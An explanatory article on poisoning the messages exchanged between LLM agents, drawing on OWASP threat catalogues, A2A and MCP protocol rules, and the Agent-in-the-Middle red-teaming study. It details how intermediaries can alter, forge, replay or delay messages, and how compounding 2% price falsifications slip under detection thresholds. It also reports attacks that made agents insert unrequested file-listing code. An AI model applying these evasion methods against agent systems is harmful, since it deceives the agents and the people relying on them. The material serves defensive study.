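# Agent communication poisoning in multi-agent LLM systems: slow degradation and rapid misinformation cascades

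## What agents send one another and what it means to poison it

Agent communication poisoning is the corruption of messages that AI agents send one another while working together on a task. The attacker alters, forges, delays or drops messages in transit, so the receiving agents reason from false input. The attacker does not need to change the agents or their stored data. The harm can be slow degradation, in which many small false inputs, each unremarkable, add up over time. It can also be a rapid cascade, in which agents accept one or a few false claims and pass them on until they have spread through much of the system. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, lists the attack as a separate threat.

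### Agents and the messages between them

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. On each pass, it reads inputs, chooses a step, and carries it out by calling a tool (such as a web search, a database query, or a payment interface) or sending a message. In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents divide a task or debate it by sending one another messages.

Developers split work this way partly to handle more of it and partly to let each agent specialise. OWASP gives the example of a software operations team in which one agent plans deployments, another monitors performance and a third rolls back changes that went wrong. There also seems to be a limit to how much a single agent can handle. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) cites benchmark evaluations in which agents with twenty or more tools picked the wrong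 one as often as half the time, though the rate varies with the model and the tools. It recommends giving each agent fewer tools and a narrower job. Agents also often represent different stakeholders, for instance in supply chains or financial transactions, as *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) points out. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have to exchange messages to do business, even if nobody chose to divide the work between them.

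A small purchasing system might have three agents. A market agent watches supplier catalogues on the open web and reports what a component costs, currently 100 per unit. A planning agent reads the report and works out how many units to buy, when, and from whom. It sends its advice to an approving agent, which can release the order. Splitting the work this way also helps security, because no single agent can both read the open web and spend money.

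The market agent's report is a finding. Other messages in such systems carry instructions ("get a quote for 500 more units"), code for another agent to run, votes on a proposed answer, or summaries of a long exchange. Some have labelled fields in a fixed format and some are plain prose. A draft submitted in January 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, contrasts these messages with the stateless requests that ordinary web services exchange. Agent messages often carry the evolving state of a conversation, the context of the task, intermediate reasoning and pieces of shared memory. A receiver may therefore get much of its information about a task from another agent's message.

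When a message arrives, the receiving agent's software places it in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions and the agent's notes, all as text. OWASP traces a family of attacks to this lack of separation between data and instructions, but a poisoned message can do harm without containing any instruction. A format check can confirm that the price field holds a number, but not that the market agent wrote that number or that a supplier charges it.

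### Topology and rounds

A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. The purchasing system is a chain, in which the market agent writes to the planning agent and the planning agent writes to the approving agent. In a tree, a coordinating agent hands out subtasks and collects the results. In a complete network, every agent can write to every other. The number of links grows much faster in a complete network than in a chain. With ten agents, a one-way chain has nine links, while a complete network has ninety, because each agent can write to nine others. A message can change on any link, but in a well-connected network there are also more routes by which a correct version might reach an agent.

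A round is one cycle in which each agent reads its incoming messages and replies. In the purchasing chain, the market agent sends its price in one round, the planning agent reads it and sends advice in the next, and the approving agent reads the advice and decides in the round after that. A false price therefore affects the purchase decision two rounds after the market agent sends it. The approving agent never sees the market report, only a recommendation to buy 500 units this week from a certain supplier, which the planning agent may have worked out correctly from the false price.

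### Poisoned messages and their neighbours

Communication poisoning happens while a message is in transit, after the sender sends it and before the receiver reads it. The attacker may be on the network or in the software that relays messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes one such attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the adversary intercepts and manipulates messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. In the purchasing system, the market agent would send and log 100, but the planning agent would read a different value.

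In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false content in data at rest, which an agent stores and later retrieves, such as the planning agent's price history. OWASP describes an attacker who repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. A planted record does damage every time the agent retrieves it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini after which wrong answers appeared weeks later. An investigator can open the stored data and look for the false entry, but a message in transit is gone once the receiver has read it. Unless somebody kept a copy from both ends of the link, there may be nothing to compare.

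In prompt injection through outside content, the attacker writes instructions into a web page, email or document that an agent will read while working. A supplier's catalogue page, for example, might contain instructions that lead the market agent to report a false price. The planning agent also receives a false message in this case, but nobody altered it in transit, so protecting the link between the two agents would not have helped.

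The same holds for a compromised agent, one whose model, instructions or credentials the attacker controls. It sends false messages under its own name, so any proof of who sent them is genuine. OWASP covers such agents in a separate entry, "rogue agents", which includes the case of an agent whose outputs carry malicious logic to every agent that uses them.

These distinctions are clear at the point of attack but become less clear afterwards. Suppose the planning agent reads a falsified price and saves a summary of the week's market that includes it. The communication poisoning has now become memory poisoning, with no further action by the attacker. The false price is stored, so it will survive a restart, and another agent may retrieve it next month without having received the original message.

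OWASP's definitions also overlap here. Its memory entry covers both short-term and long-term memory, and Sotiropoulos explicitly counts the context window as a target of memory poisoning. Taken literally, this would make every poisoned message a case of memory poisoning as soon as the receiver reads it. Drawing the line at the moment of reading avoids the problem but is somewhat artificial. According to the IETF draft, transport-layer security can protect a message in transit but does not ensure that its meaning survives several hops, intermediaries and storage layers.

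A false report affects the planning agent the same way wherever it originated, because the same words arrive in the same place. If researchers plant a false claim inside one agent and watch it spread, their result is evidence of what a poisoned message could do once it arrives, but not of how hard it is to tamper with a link between agents.

### Where the slow and fast forms come from

The distinction between slow and fast poisoning comes from a single sentence in version 1.1 of OWASP's catalogue, dated December 2025. The catalogue lists agent communication poisoning as threat T12 and gives five short scenarios. In Scenario 3, an attacker plants false data in the network of agents. This can cause a "stealthy degradation attack", which gradually weakens the agents' reasoning, or a "rapid misinformation cascade", in which the false information spreads from agent to agent. OWASP doesn't give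 a time scale for either form or say how to tell when one becomes the other.

In Scenario 1, an attacker feeds misleading information into agents' messages and gradually steers the system towards other objectives, which is also slow degradation. In Scenario 2 the attacker forges messages that announce a consensus, and in Scenario 5 the attacker stirs up artificial disagreement among agents. Scenario 4 covers the interception, modification and delay of messages. Scenario 3 does not specify how the false data got in, so slow and fast poisoning in transit is a combination of Scenarios 3 and 4.

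OWASP writes that this threat (T12), like memory poisoning, targets "transient and dynamic data". The contrast is with static data, meaning a model's training data or the embeddings (numerical representations of documents) from which a system looks up passages. OWASP thus groups messages and memory together as data that changes while the system runs. It still distinguishes them by duration, since it describes the target of memory poisoning as "persistent agent memory" in that threat's own entry and the data in T12 as transient.

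The catalogue treats two related dangers elsewhere. One is flooding, in which an attacker does damage by sending a large volume of messages or repeating a claim many times. It comes closest to the scenarios about rogue agents and human attacks on the system, in which excessive task requests overwhelm it. The other is falsehoods that a model makes up, which the entry on "cascading hallucinations" covers. These can start a rapid cascade without any attacker. In OWASP's example, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents validate the error and act on it.

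OWASP's shorter and better-known list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, appeared in the same month. OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners worked on it. Two of its entries correspond to T12. ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers missing encryption, authentication or checks of meaning that let an attacker tamper with messages or replay old ones. Sotiropoulos, who chairs the Top 10, gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, so that other agents send it their coordination messages. ASI08, cascading failures, covers a single fault or malicious event that spreads across connected agents. His example is a security system in which one agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the agents downstream trust the alert and shut down parts of the network that were not under attack.

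ASI07 thus describes the vulnerability and ASI08 a possible consequence. Slow degradation doesn't fit this scheme well. ASI07 covers the tampering that would cause it, but ASI08 starts from a single event, and in slow degradation no single event has much effect.

OWASP's contributors listed what could go wrong, which is useful for preparing a defence but doesn't show how often attacks occur. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist in their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that "These are not theoretical risks". For six of the ten entries, they name an incident or demonstrated exploit, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. They name none for ASI07 or ASI08.

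Other lists also suggest that the threat is worth taking seriously, but they don't give its frequency either. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) lists failures in communication between agents among those new to agentic AI. Microsoft (2026) revised the taxonomy in June 2026 and added an entry on abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools. Nguyen and colleagues identified 193 threats to multi-agent systems from about 1,700 candidates that a generative model had drafted and an expert had reviewed. They then scored 16 security frameworks on how much of this list each covered, and OWASP's scored highest, at 65.3%.

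The closest thing to a ranking is a December 2025 survey of contributors to AIVSS, a scoring system for agentic risks that OWASP also publishes. Respondents rated the category that corresponds to ASI07 in the upper middle for severity. They rated cascading failures lower on average, apparently because they saw them as damage that follows from an earlier failure. The average scores were fairly close together and reflect opinions about severity.

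### An attacker on the first link

An attacker now gains access to the link between the market agent and the planning agent, and can read, change and forge messages there but do nothing else. The three agents work as their developers intended, the price history has not been tampered with, and the attacker can't access the link to the approving agent. The component still costs 100, and the market agent reports 100 every day.

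One option is slow degradation, in which the attacker raises the price a little each day before it reaches the planning agent. Each altered report looks like an ordinary market movement, but the gap between the price the market agent sends and the price the planning agent receives keeps growing. The planning agent's advice shifts as a result, perhaps towards buying early or towards a rival supplier that now appears cheaper.

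The attacker could instead send one false report, in the market agent's name, that the supplier has gone bankrupt. The planning agent advises an emergency order elsewhere, and the approving agent releases the money a round later. With only three agents the cascade is short, but a company might also connect a scheduling agent and a finance agent to the same plan, and both would then rely on the false report. A phone call to the supplier would expose it within minutes, but someone would have to think of calling before the order went out. Checking the price against the catalogue would expose the other attack, although in the first few days the difference might be mistaken for rounding.

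## How a message is corrupted between sender and receiver

In the attack on the purchasing system, the attacker started with access to the link between the market agent and the planning agent. In a deployed system, that link may consist of several machines and programs, some owned by other companies, and an attacker needs to control only one machine or program.

An attacker on the route may be able to read, alter, forge, replay, delay or drop messages. Reading a report reveals the price and the market agent's usual wording, which helps the attacker write a convincing fake. Altering the report changes the price from 100 to some other number. Forging creates a report that the market agent never sent, while replaying delivers an old one, such as last month's price, as if it were new. The attacker can also delay a report until the planning agent has made its decision. Replay and delay are easy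 to overlook because the message is genuine and the price was correct when the market agent sent it.

### The route of one message

Suppose the market agent runs on a rented cloud server and the planning agent in the company's own data centre. The price report first crosses the cables and routers between the two. Anyone who controls one of these has all six powers over an unencrypted message.

At the edge of the company's network, the report reaches a gateway, a server that takes in requests for many internal services, checks their credentials and forwards them. It usually has to decrypt a request to do this. An API router does a similar job further along, passing requests from an agent's software to one of several companies that host language models. Even if the planning agent's software received the correct price, a router could change it before it reached the model.

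A message broker may sit behind the gateway, holding messages in queues until receivers are ready for them. An attacker who controls the broker can replay old messages without having recorded them, because the broker may still have copies. The attacker can also delay one queue while the others run normally, so the system as a whole seems to be working.

Many systems also have an orchestrator, a program or agent that decides which agent acts next and what that agent reads. The orchestrator often builds an agent's input from several earlier messages and shortens them to fit. If an attacker makes the orchestrator leave out the market report, the planning agent may never learn that the report existed.

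In some systems, agents communicate by posting to a shared board, such as a database table or a running log of the conversation, instead of messaging each other directly. One altered entry then reaches every agent that reads the board. Because the board also stores information, tampering with it can resemble either communication poisoning or memory poisoning. An entry that someone changes minutes before an agent first reads it is much like an altered message, while one that agents consult for weeks is more like a false memory.

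The last point on the route is a relaying agent, such as the planning agent in the purchasing chain, which passes the market agent's price to the approving agent as advice. Other agents expect a relaying agent to reword what it receives, so a change doesn't look suspicious. A relaying agent controlled by an attacker is both a compromised sender on its own link and an intermediary for the original price. An honest relaying agent can also distort a message, for example by leaving out a caveat, so a difference between the first and last versions doesn't prove an attack.

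The table lists what an attacker can do at each point if the system has no protection beyond encrypted connections.

| Point on the route | What an attacker in control of it can do |
|---|---|
| Network link without encryption | Read, alter, forge, replay, delay and drop |
| Network link with encryption | Delay and drop; also see when messages pass and roughly how long they are |
| Gateway or API router | All six, for any traffic it decrypts |
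| Message broker | All six, including replay from its own stored copies |
| Orchestrator | All six, and choose which agent reads what |
| Shared board | All six, for every reader at once; with permission only to post, forge new entries |
| Relaying agent | Read, alter, delay or drop what it passes on; repeat old reports or invent new ones |

### Hop-by-hop and end-to-end protection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, takes most of these powers away from an attacker on a network link. The two ends of a connection agree on secret keys, and the sender attaches to each piece of data a short code computed from the data and a key. An attacker who changes the data can't compute the matching code, so the receiver rejects it. The code also depends on the piece's position in the sequence, so the receiver rejects pieces that the attacker repeats or reorders within the connection.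 The attacker can still slow the connection down or cut it.

This protection ends where the connection ends. The market agent's connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the report and opens a second connection to the broker. The broker opens a third to the planning agent. If an attacker at the gateway changes 100 to 104 between the first and second connections, the gateway encrypts 104 correctly and every later check succeeds.

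Gateways often have a practical reason to look inside messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to the announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), remote servers previously needed "deep packet inspection at the gateway", which means opening each message to find out what it is for. The new version lets a gateway route messages by reading a header that names the requested operation, without parsing the body. But HTTPS encrypts the header along with the body, so the gateway still has to decrypt the request and can then read both.

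Valid login credentials don't show that a message is unaltered. Agents commonly identify themselves with a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. The token is sent with the message but doesn't depend on its contents, so an intermediary that decrypts the request can keep the token, replace the body and forward the request. The receiver will still see valid credentials.

Under end-to-end protection, the sender signs the message body with a key that no intermediary has, and the receiver checks the signature on arrival. According to the documentation for AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, TLS authenticates a connection, while the signature on an agent description travels with the document and remains valid after someone has cached it, saved it to disk or passed it through a registry. A signature on a price report would likewise expose the change from 100 to 104,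 but it wouldn't stop the gateway from dropping the report or delaying it for a day.

### Agents that share a process

Most of these intermediaries disappear if all three agents run inside one program. The market agent's report is then text in the computer's memory, which one function passes to another without a network link, gateway or broker. To change the text, an attacker would generally have to run code inside the program or tamper with a software library it uses. An attacker who can do that can probably also change the agents' instructions, and so has little reason to alter their messages.

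Messages can still be corrupted if the program contains an orchestrator that shortens them or keeps a shared log that every agent reads. If the model runs at an outside provider, each agent's context, including the messages it has received, also leaves the program whenever the agent takes a step. An API router on that path could rewrite those messages.

It is hard to say how many real systems are of this kind. OWASP reports that most agent deployments keep an agent's capabilities, such as planning, memory and tool use, inside one piece of software and don't expose them as separate services. This doesn't show how developers connect several agents, but it suggests that they avoid splitting a system up when they can, since OWASP adds that doing so makes it considerably more complex. Agents that belong to different companies have to run separately, and their messages will normally cross networks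 that neither company fully controls.

### What A2A and MCP require

Messages between companies depend heavily on the standards that both sides follow. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents, while MCP covers communication between an agent and its tools. Both were revised in 2026. MCP's new version came out on 28 July, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. In standards like these, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that allows exceptions, and "may" an option.

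The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents much like ordinary business software on the web. Production systems must encrypt their connections, and the receiving agent must authenticate every request using a method it has announced, such as an API key or a certificate. Version 1.0 also requires the receiving agent to check that the caller has permission for each operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes. These rules make it hard for an outsider to pose as a client, but they don't show that the text of the request is what the client wrote.

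Red Hat (2025) explained in August, before version 1.0, that A2A puts an agent's identity in the HTTP header of each request, not in the message itself. Version 1.0 keeps this arrangement. Its authentication and security rules include a detailed signature format for Agent Cards, the files in which agents publish their address, skills and login requirements, but none for message bodies. Two companies could agree on their own signature and attach it to messages through an extension, but a third company that followed only the standard wouldn't know to check it.

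A2A also authenticates replies less strictly than requests. Suppose the planning agent asks the market agent for today's price. The request carries the planning agent's credentials, which the market agent must check. For the reply, the planning agent relies on the certificate that the server presented when the connection opened, and the specification only recommends that clients validate it. If a gateway answers for the market agent, the certificate identifies only the gateway.

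A2A also lets the market agent send its result later, as a notification to a web address that the planning agent has registered. The notification must carry credentials, and the planning agent must check them. The planning agent should also check that the notification belongs to a task it started, which would catch some replayed messages. According to the specification, duplicate deliveries can happen in normal operation and should be handled so that a repeat has no further effect. A sender may give up after a set number of failed attempts, so an attacker who blocks the notifications for long enough could stop the price from arriving this way, although the planning agent can still ask for the status of the task.

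Credentials can leak along a chain of agents. An A2A agent may need a credential partway through a task, for example to authorize a payment. The A2A specification recommends delivering the credential directly to that agent. If the agents have agreed to pass credentials inside their messages, every agent in the chain can see them, and a compromised agent relaying the messages could save one and later use it to forge requests. The specification therefore recommends tying the credential to the agent that asked for it, so the others can't use it.

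MCP makes authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Systems that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow a scheme based on OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and must then send a bearer token with every request. The tool server must confirm that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other servers. These checks prevent a malicious server from using a token it receives to access another server. They don't protect the body of a request from a gateway in front of the intended server.

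The 2026 revision of MCP mainly made the protocol stateless, so servers no longer have to track sessions between requests. It also tightened the rules on how clients obtain their tokens. Clients must now check which authorization server sent a response if the response names one, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, notes that client credentials remain tied to the server that issued them. These rules make it harder to steal an identity but, like the rest of the authorization scheme, they don't provide a signature over a message's content. The scheme doesn't apply to tools that run on the same computer as the agent and exchange text with it through standard input and output. Those tools should take their credentials from the local environment.

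### The Agent-in-the-Middle study

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* measured what an attacker can achieve from one of these positions. The attacker controlled the messages that a single agent received, but not the agents themselves, their tools or the messages to other agents. It had information about the system's task, but not about its topology or models. The attacker was a language model that read what the other agents sent to the victim and wrote instructions for the victim, which it revised after each exchange.

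The researchers assumed that the interception had succeeded and didn't break into a real network, so the results don't show how hard it is to intercept messages. They published the study in 2025 but ran the agents on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the figures come from an older generation of models.

The researchers built their test systems in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for making agents converse, and tried four topologies. The chain and the complete network had three agents each. The tree had six agents, with two parents that had two children each. In the fourth, they connected four agents at random before each task. The tasks were multiple-choice biology and physics questions from the MMLU test and short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

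The attacker tried either to make the system refuse to answer or to make it do something specific that nobody had asked for. On the multiple-choice questions, the specific goal was to submit a letter four places after the correct one, such as E for A. On the programming problems, it was to add a function that lists the names of files in users' folders. The table gives the attack success rate for these specific goals in AutoGen.

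| Topology | Biology | Physics | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 45.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Complete network | 43.9% | 50.9% | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| Random | 51.5% | 40.8% | 82.6% | 76.8% |

On the biology questions, the attack succeeded more than twice as often in the chain as in the complete network. The researchers attribute this to discussion, which gives agents a chance to notice and challenge a strange demand. In the three-agent chain, the last agent receives messages only from the victim, so it never receives the first agent's correct reasoning.

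The complete network's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. Its three agents speak in a fixed order, and the 43.9% comes from intercepting messages to the second. When the researchers intercepted messages to the third agent instead, the success rate rose to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. The systems also differed in more than topology, since the last agent in the chain submitted the final answer, while in the complete network a separate language model read the whole discussion and decided.

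There is also some doubt about the 43.9%. According to the study's description of its setup, the attacker runs on GPT-4o by default, but a later comparison of models lists the same 43.9% for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and 57.9% for GPT-4o. The Camel results on biology are also inconsistent. One table gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete network, while two others reverse these figures. In AutoGen, the gap between the chain and the complete network is large under either reading, but its exact size is uncertain.

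Topology made much less difference on the programming problems, where the attack succeeded at least 73.1% of the time across both frameworks and all four topologies. The researchers suggest that agents accept an extra function more easily because the program still solves the original problem, whereas a wrong answer to a biology question contradicts what the other agents have worked out. If they are right, discussion protects mainly against false messages that conflict with information the agents already have. The planning agent has no independent information about a component's current price, so it might readily accept a false one.

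Making the system refuse was also easy. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 99.3% and were above 80% in 23 of the 32 combinations of framework, topology and task. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could drop the messages instead, but a refusal looks like the agents' own decision.

The attack succeeded more often when the attacker wrote more persuasively. In AutoGen's complete network, the least persuasive version succeeded on 13.6% of the biology questions and the most persuasive on 43.9%. Stronger models made attackers more successful and systems more resistant. It is therefore difficult to predict what the same experiment would find in late 2026, because attackers and defenders have both gained access to much better models since the original experiment.

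The researchers then tested MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company, again using GPT-4o and trying to insert the unwanted function. MetaGPT passes work from product manager to architect, project manager, engineer and finally tester. On one set of development tasks, the attack succeeded every time, whichever of the first four roles they targeted. On HumanEval, success ranged from 75.7% for the engineer to 98.3% for the architect. Although the engineer writes the code, attacks on any of the three earlier roles succeeded more often on both HumanEval and MBPP. Apparently the later agents treated the unwanted function as part of the specification and built it.

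ChatDev resisted the attack better for some roles. Intercepting messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer never worked, while success was between 45.4% and 55.9% for the chief technology officer and between 60.1% and 69.3% for the programmer. ChatDev divides the work into phases and fixes the goal and output of each. In the first phase, for instance, the agents may discuss only what type of product to make, so a demand about code is off topic. The two vulnerable roles take part in the coding phase, where such a demand is relevant.

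ChatDev's phases are the closest thing to a defence in the study, though its developers hadn't designed them as one. The main experiments include no defence, so the success rates apply to undefended systems. The researchers discuss having a monitor read every message, but they didn't test one. The systems were also small, with at most six agents in the four topologies, and all the models came from the GPT family.

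The content of the attacks also limits the results. The attacker sent instructions, some of them quite odd, and the researchers counted how often the system obeyed. Accepting a report that a component costs 104 doesn't require the planning agent to do anything unusual, so agents may be more likely to believe such a report than to obey a strange order, but the study didn't test this.

### Demonstrated attacks and real cases

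Several demonstrations against A2A put the attacker at one end of the conversation rather than between two honest agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two techniques that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In "shadowing", an attacker publishes a copy of a trusted agent's card with a different address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. In "context poisoning", the card's description contains instructions that enter the context of any agent that reads it. Ghumare calls these "field cases" but doesn't name a victim or give a date.

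In two demonstrations from 2025, the victim had a genuine connection to a dishonest agent, so protecting the connection wouldn't have helped. The security company Trustwave built an agent whose card exaggerated its abilities, so that a coordinating agent chose it for tasks that should have gone to other agents. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated "session smuggling", in which a malicious remote agent slips extra instructions into an ongoing conversation with another agent. Ghumare points out that a valid signature on a card shows that nobody has changed it, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

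An attacker on the route could also alter an honest agent's card while another agent is downloading it. AG2's developers warn that this could send later requests to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the agent doesn't have. They describe this as a danger that signing the card prevents, and don't report that it has happened.

None of these is a recorded case of an intermediary changing messages between two honest agents in a live system, and OWASP named no incident for insecure communication between agents when it published its Top 10. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such tampering is rare, because it would be hard to notice. Ghumare points out that a request can now pass through A2A to an agent that calls MCP tools through a gateway, and that each layer keeps its own records. If the gateway changed the price, the two agents' logs would differ,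 but they might belong to different companies, and someone would have to suspect a problem before asking to compare them.

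## How small false inputs add up over time

If a gateway changes one price by a few percent, the next correct report can undo the error. Small errors add up only if each one carries into the next round. In most multi-agent systems, this happens because agents reuse earlier messages, though OWASP doesn't identify a mechanism when it describes slow degradation.

### How an error becomes the next baseline

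When the planning agent reads today's price, its context usually also holds previous reports, its own notes and the advice it gave last week. It needs these to judge whether a price of 104 is high or low. The obvious comparison is yesterday's report of 102. If that figure was already false, the agent is using a false baseline, and the next small error looks as ordinary as the last one.

The planning agent's own output can come back to it in the same way. On day five, it writes that prices are rising and that the company should buy early. On day ten, it rereads that sentence in the conversation and may treat the rise as an established trend. The approving agent has meanwhile released orders at 104 and 108, so 110 looks normal to it. The agents drew reasonable conclusions from false data without the attacker altering any of their advice, and those conclusions stay in the context even if the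 attacker leaves.

A planning agent that started each day with an empty context and read only that day's price would not carry over the previous day's error. But it also couldn't notice a real trend, which is one reason developers keep the history.

### Fifteen price reports

Suppose the planning agent's software rejects any price that differs from the last accepted price by more than 5%. The rule blocks typing errors and crude attacks, such as a jump from 100 to 140. The attacker on the link therefore raises each report by only 2% over the last. Starting from 100, the planning agent reads 102 on the first day, 104.04 on the second and 106.12 on the third, and the software accepts every report.

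After 15 reports, the planning agent's price is 100 × 1.02^15, or almost 135. The component still costs 100, so the agent's figure is about 35% too high. Fifteen separate rises of 2 would have added only 30. The rest comes from compounding, because each later rise is 2% of a price the attacker had already raised.

A rule that compared each report with a fixed value of 100 would reject the third report, but it would soon reject honest reports too, because real prices move. A compromise is to compare each report with the average of the previous 30, which also catches the 2% attack on the third day. An attacker who raised the price by 0.3% a day would still pass this check, but would need about 100 reports to reach the same level.

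A worse weakness of the original rule is that it can end up rejecting the correct price. By the third report, the true price is already 5.8% below the accepted one. If the attacker stops after day 15, the market agent's genuine report of 100 is 26% below the accepted price, so the rule rejects it. If the software then keeps using the last accepted price without alerting anyone, the error could stay at 35% indefinitely. If it alerts a person whenever it rejects a report, someone may discover the attack on the first morning after it stops.

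### A simple averaging model

In the price attack, the false value rises every day. An attacker can also repeat one fixed claim and let its influence build up. A 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot helps show how this happens. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The weights don't depend on what anyone says, so the network alone determines how beliefs combine, according to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026).

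Suppose for simplicity that all the agents in a group share one belief. Let e be its error, on a scale where 0 is the truth and 1 is the false claim. In each round, the group gives weight 0.1 to the false claim and 0.9 to what it already believes:

e(next round) = 0.9 × e(this round) + 0.1

If the group starts from the truth, its error is 10% of the gap between the truth and the false claim after one round and 19% after two. After t rounds it is 1 − 0.9^t, or 52% after 7 rounds and 90% after 22. If the true price is 100 and the false claim is 140, the group estimates a price of about 121 after 7 rounds and 136 after 22. The largest step is the first, from 100 to 104, so every step would pass the 5% rule.

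A smaller weight only delays the result. With a weight of 0.01, the group still ends up at the false claim, although it takes 69 rounds to get halfway. What limits the error is a source of true information outside the group, such as the supplier's catalogue. If the group gives this source weight w in every round, the equation becomes:

e(next round) = (0.9 − w) × e(this round) + 0.1

The error then stops growing at 0.1/(0.1 + w), where the two pulls balance. For w = 0.3, this is 25%.

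| Weight on the true source | Error after 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 22 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 52% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

The true source limits the error but doesn't remove it while the attack continues. Even if the source has a weight of 0.9, the largest this model allows, the error would settle at 10%. The group also needs the source to recover once the attack stops. If the group then gives the attacker's former weight to its own belief, an error with w = 0.3 shrinks by 30% per round and falls below a tenth of its original size within seven rounds. Without a true source, the error stays where it was because the agents can only average one another's opinions. An attacker who can also block the catalogue data reduces w to zero, so the source can no longer limit the error or help the group recover.

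### Where LLM agents depart from the averaging model

DeGroot's averaging model fits some LLM agents, which is a little surprising because they read arguments and don't compute averages. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), discussions among agents running on DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 followed the model closely, but those among agents running on Mistral Large did not. Across the language models in the study, the agents' openness to the group's opinion averaged above 80%. These language models date from about 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

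Agents can also hold on to their initial beliefs. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an extension of DeGroot's, represents this as a constant pull towards each agent's initial belief. In the equation above, this pull works like the weight w as long as the initial belief was true. Unlike a catalogue, though, the initial belief isn't updated when the price changes.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that this extended model closely matches the behavior of groups of LLM agents from several model families. They also found that one very stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a whole group. Making the other agents more stubborn protects them but makes it harder for the group to agree. The attacker in their study uses an agent's prompt to make it insist on a wrong answer. This is more like the repeated claim in the averaging model than the rising price,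 because the false input doesn't grow in small steps.

Neither model includes the leanings that agents get from training. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated discussions of contested topics among agents from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They assigned each agent an initial opinion and used another language model to turn its posts into numbers. Adding a pull towards an opinion that depended on the language model and the topic reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The simulations had no attacker, but such a pull could work against an attacker's false claim or in its favour, depending on the model's training. A language model probably has no strong leaning about today's price of a component, so the pull may matter less in the purchasing system.

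Averaging also can't take a group outside the range of opinions it started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves this for both models and argues that they therefore cannot describe a deliberation that leaves that range. In the price example, agents that averaged could never expect a price above the attacker's 140, but agents that reason might take a series of rises as a sign of a shortage and plan for 150.

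The fixed weight of 0.1 is another simplification. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* distinguishes the messages an agent can see from each source's actual influence on its beliefs. A well-argued message may influence an agent far more than a bare number, and the same source may lose influence after an obvious mistake. The 7 and 22 rounds therefore illustrate how the error grows, but they don't predict how long an attack on a real system would take.

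### Surge, bias and geometric attacks

Engineers who protect industrial plants studied false measurements long before LLM agents existed. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated chemical reactor that normally ran at 2,700 kPa and became unsafe above 3,000 kPa. The attacker falsified the sensor readings sent to the reactor's controller and tried to raise the pressure without triggering an alarm. The alarm went off when the accumulated difference between expected and received readings exceeded a set limit.

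The researchers compared three ways of using this limited room for error. In a surge attack, the attacker immediately falsifies the readings as much as possible, then reduces the error to stay just below the alarm level. In a bias attack, the attacker adds the same small error to every reading. In a geometric attack, the error starts very small and grows, so most of the damage comes at the end.

The surge attack did little harm because the reactor responded slowly, and the pressure was only starting to change by the time the attacker had to back off. Geometric attacks were the most successful. With the researchers' alarm settings, the hidden attacks went unnoticed but didn't make the plant unsafe.

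For the bias attack, the researchers calculated how much error an attacker can add to each reading without setting off the alarm. Let b be the error allowed in each reading and τ the total excess allowed before the alarm goes off. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for n readings can add at most τ/n + b to each, so staying hidden longer means adding less. Suppose the company had such an alarm on its price reports, with b = 1 and τ = 20. An attacker could add 5 to each report if they needed to stay hidden for five reports, 2 for twenty reports, and only 1 to stay hidden forever.

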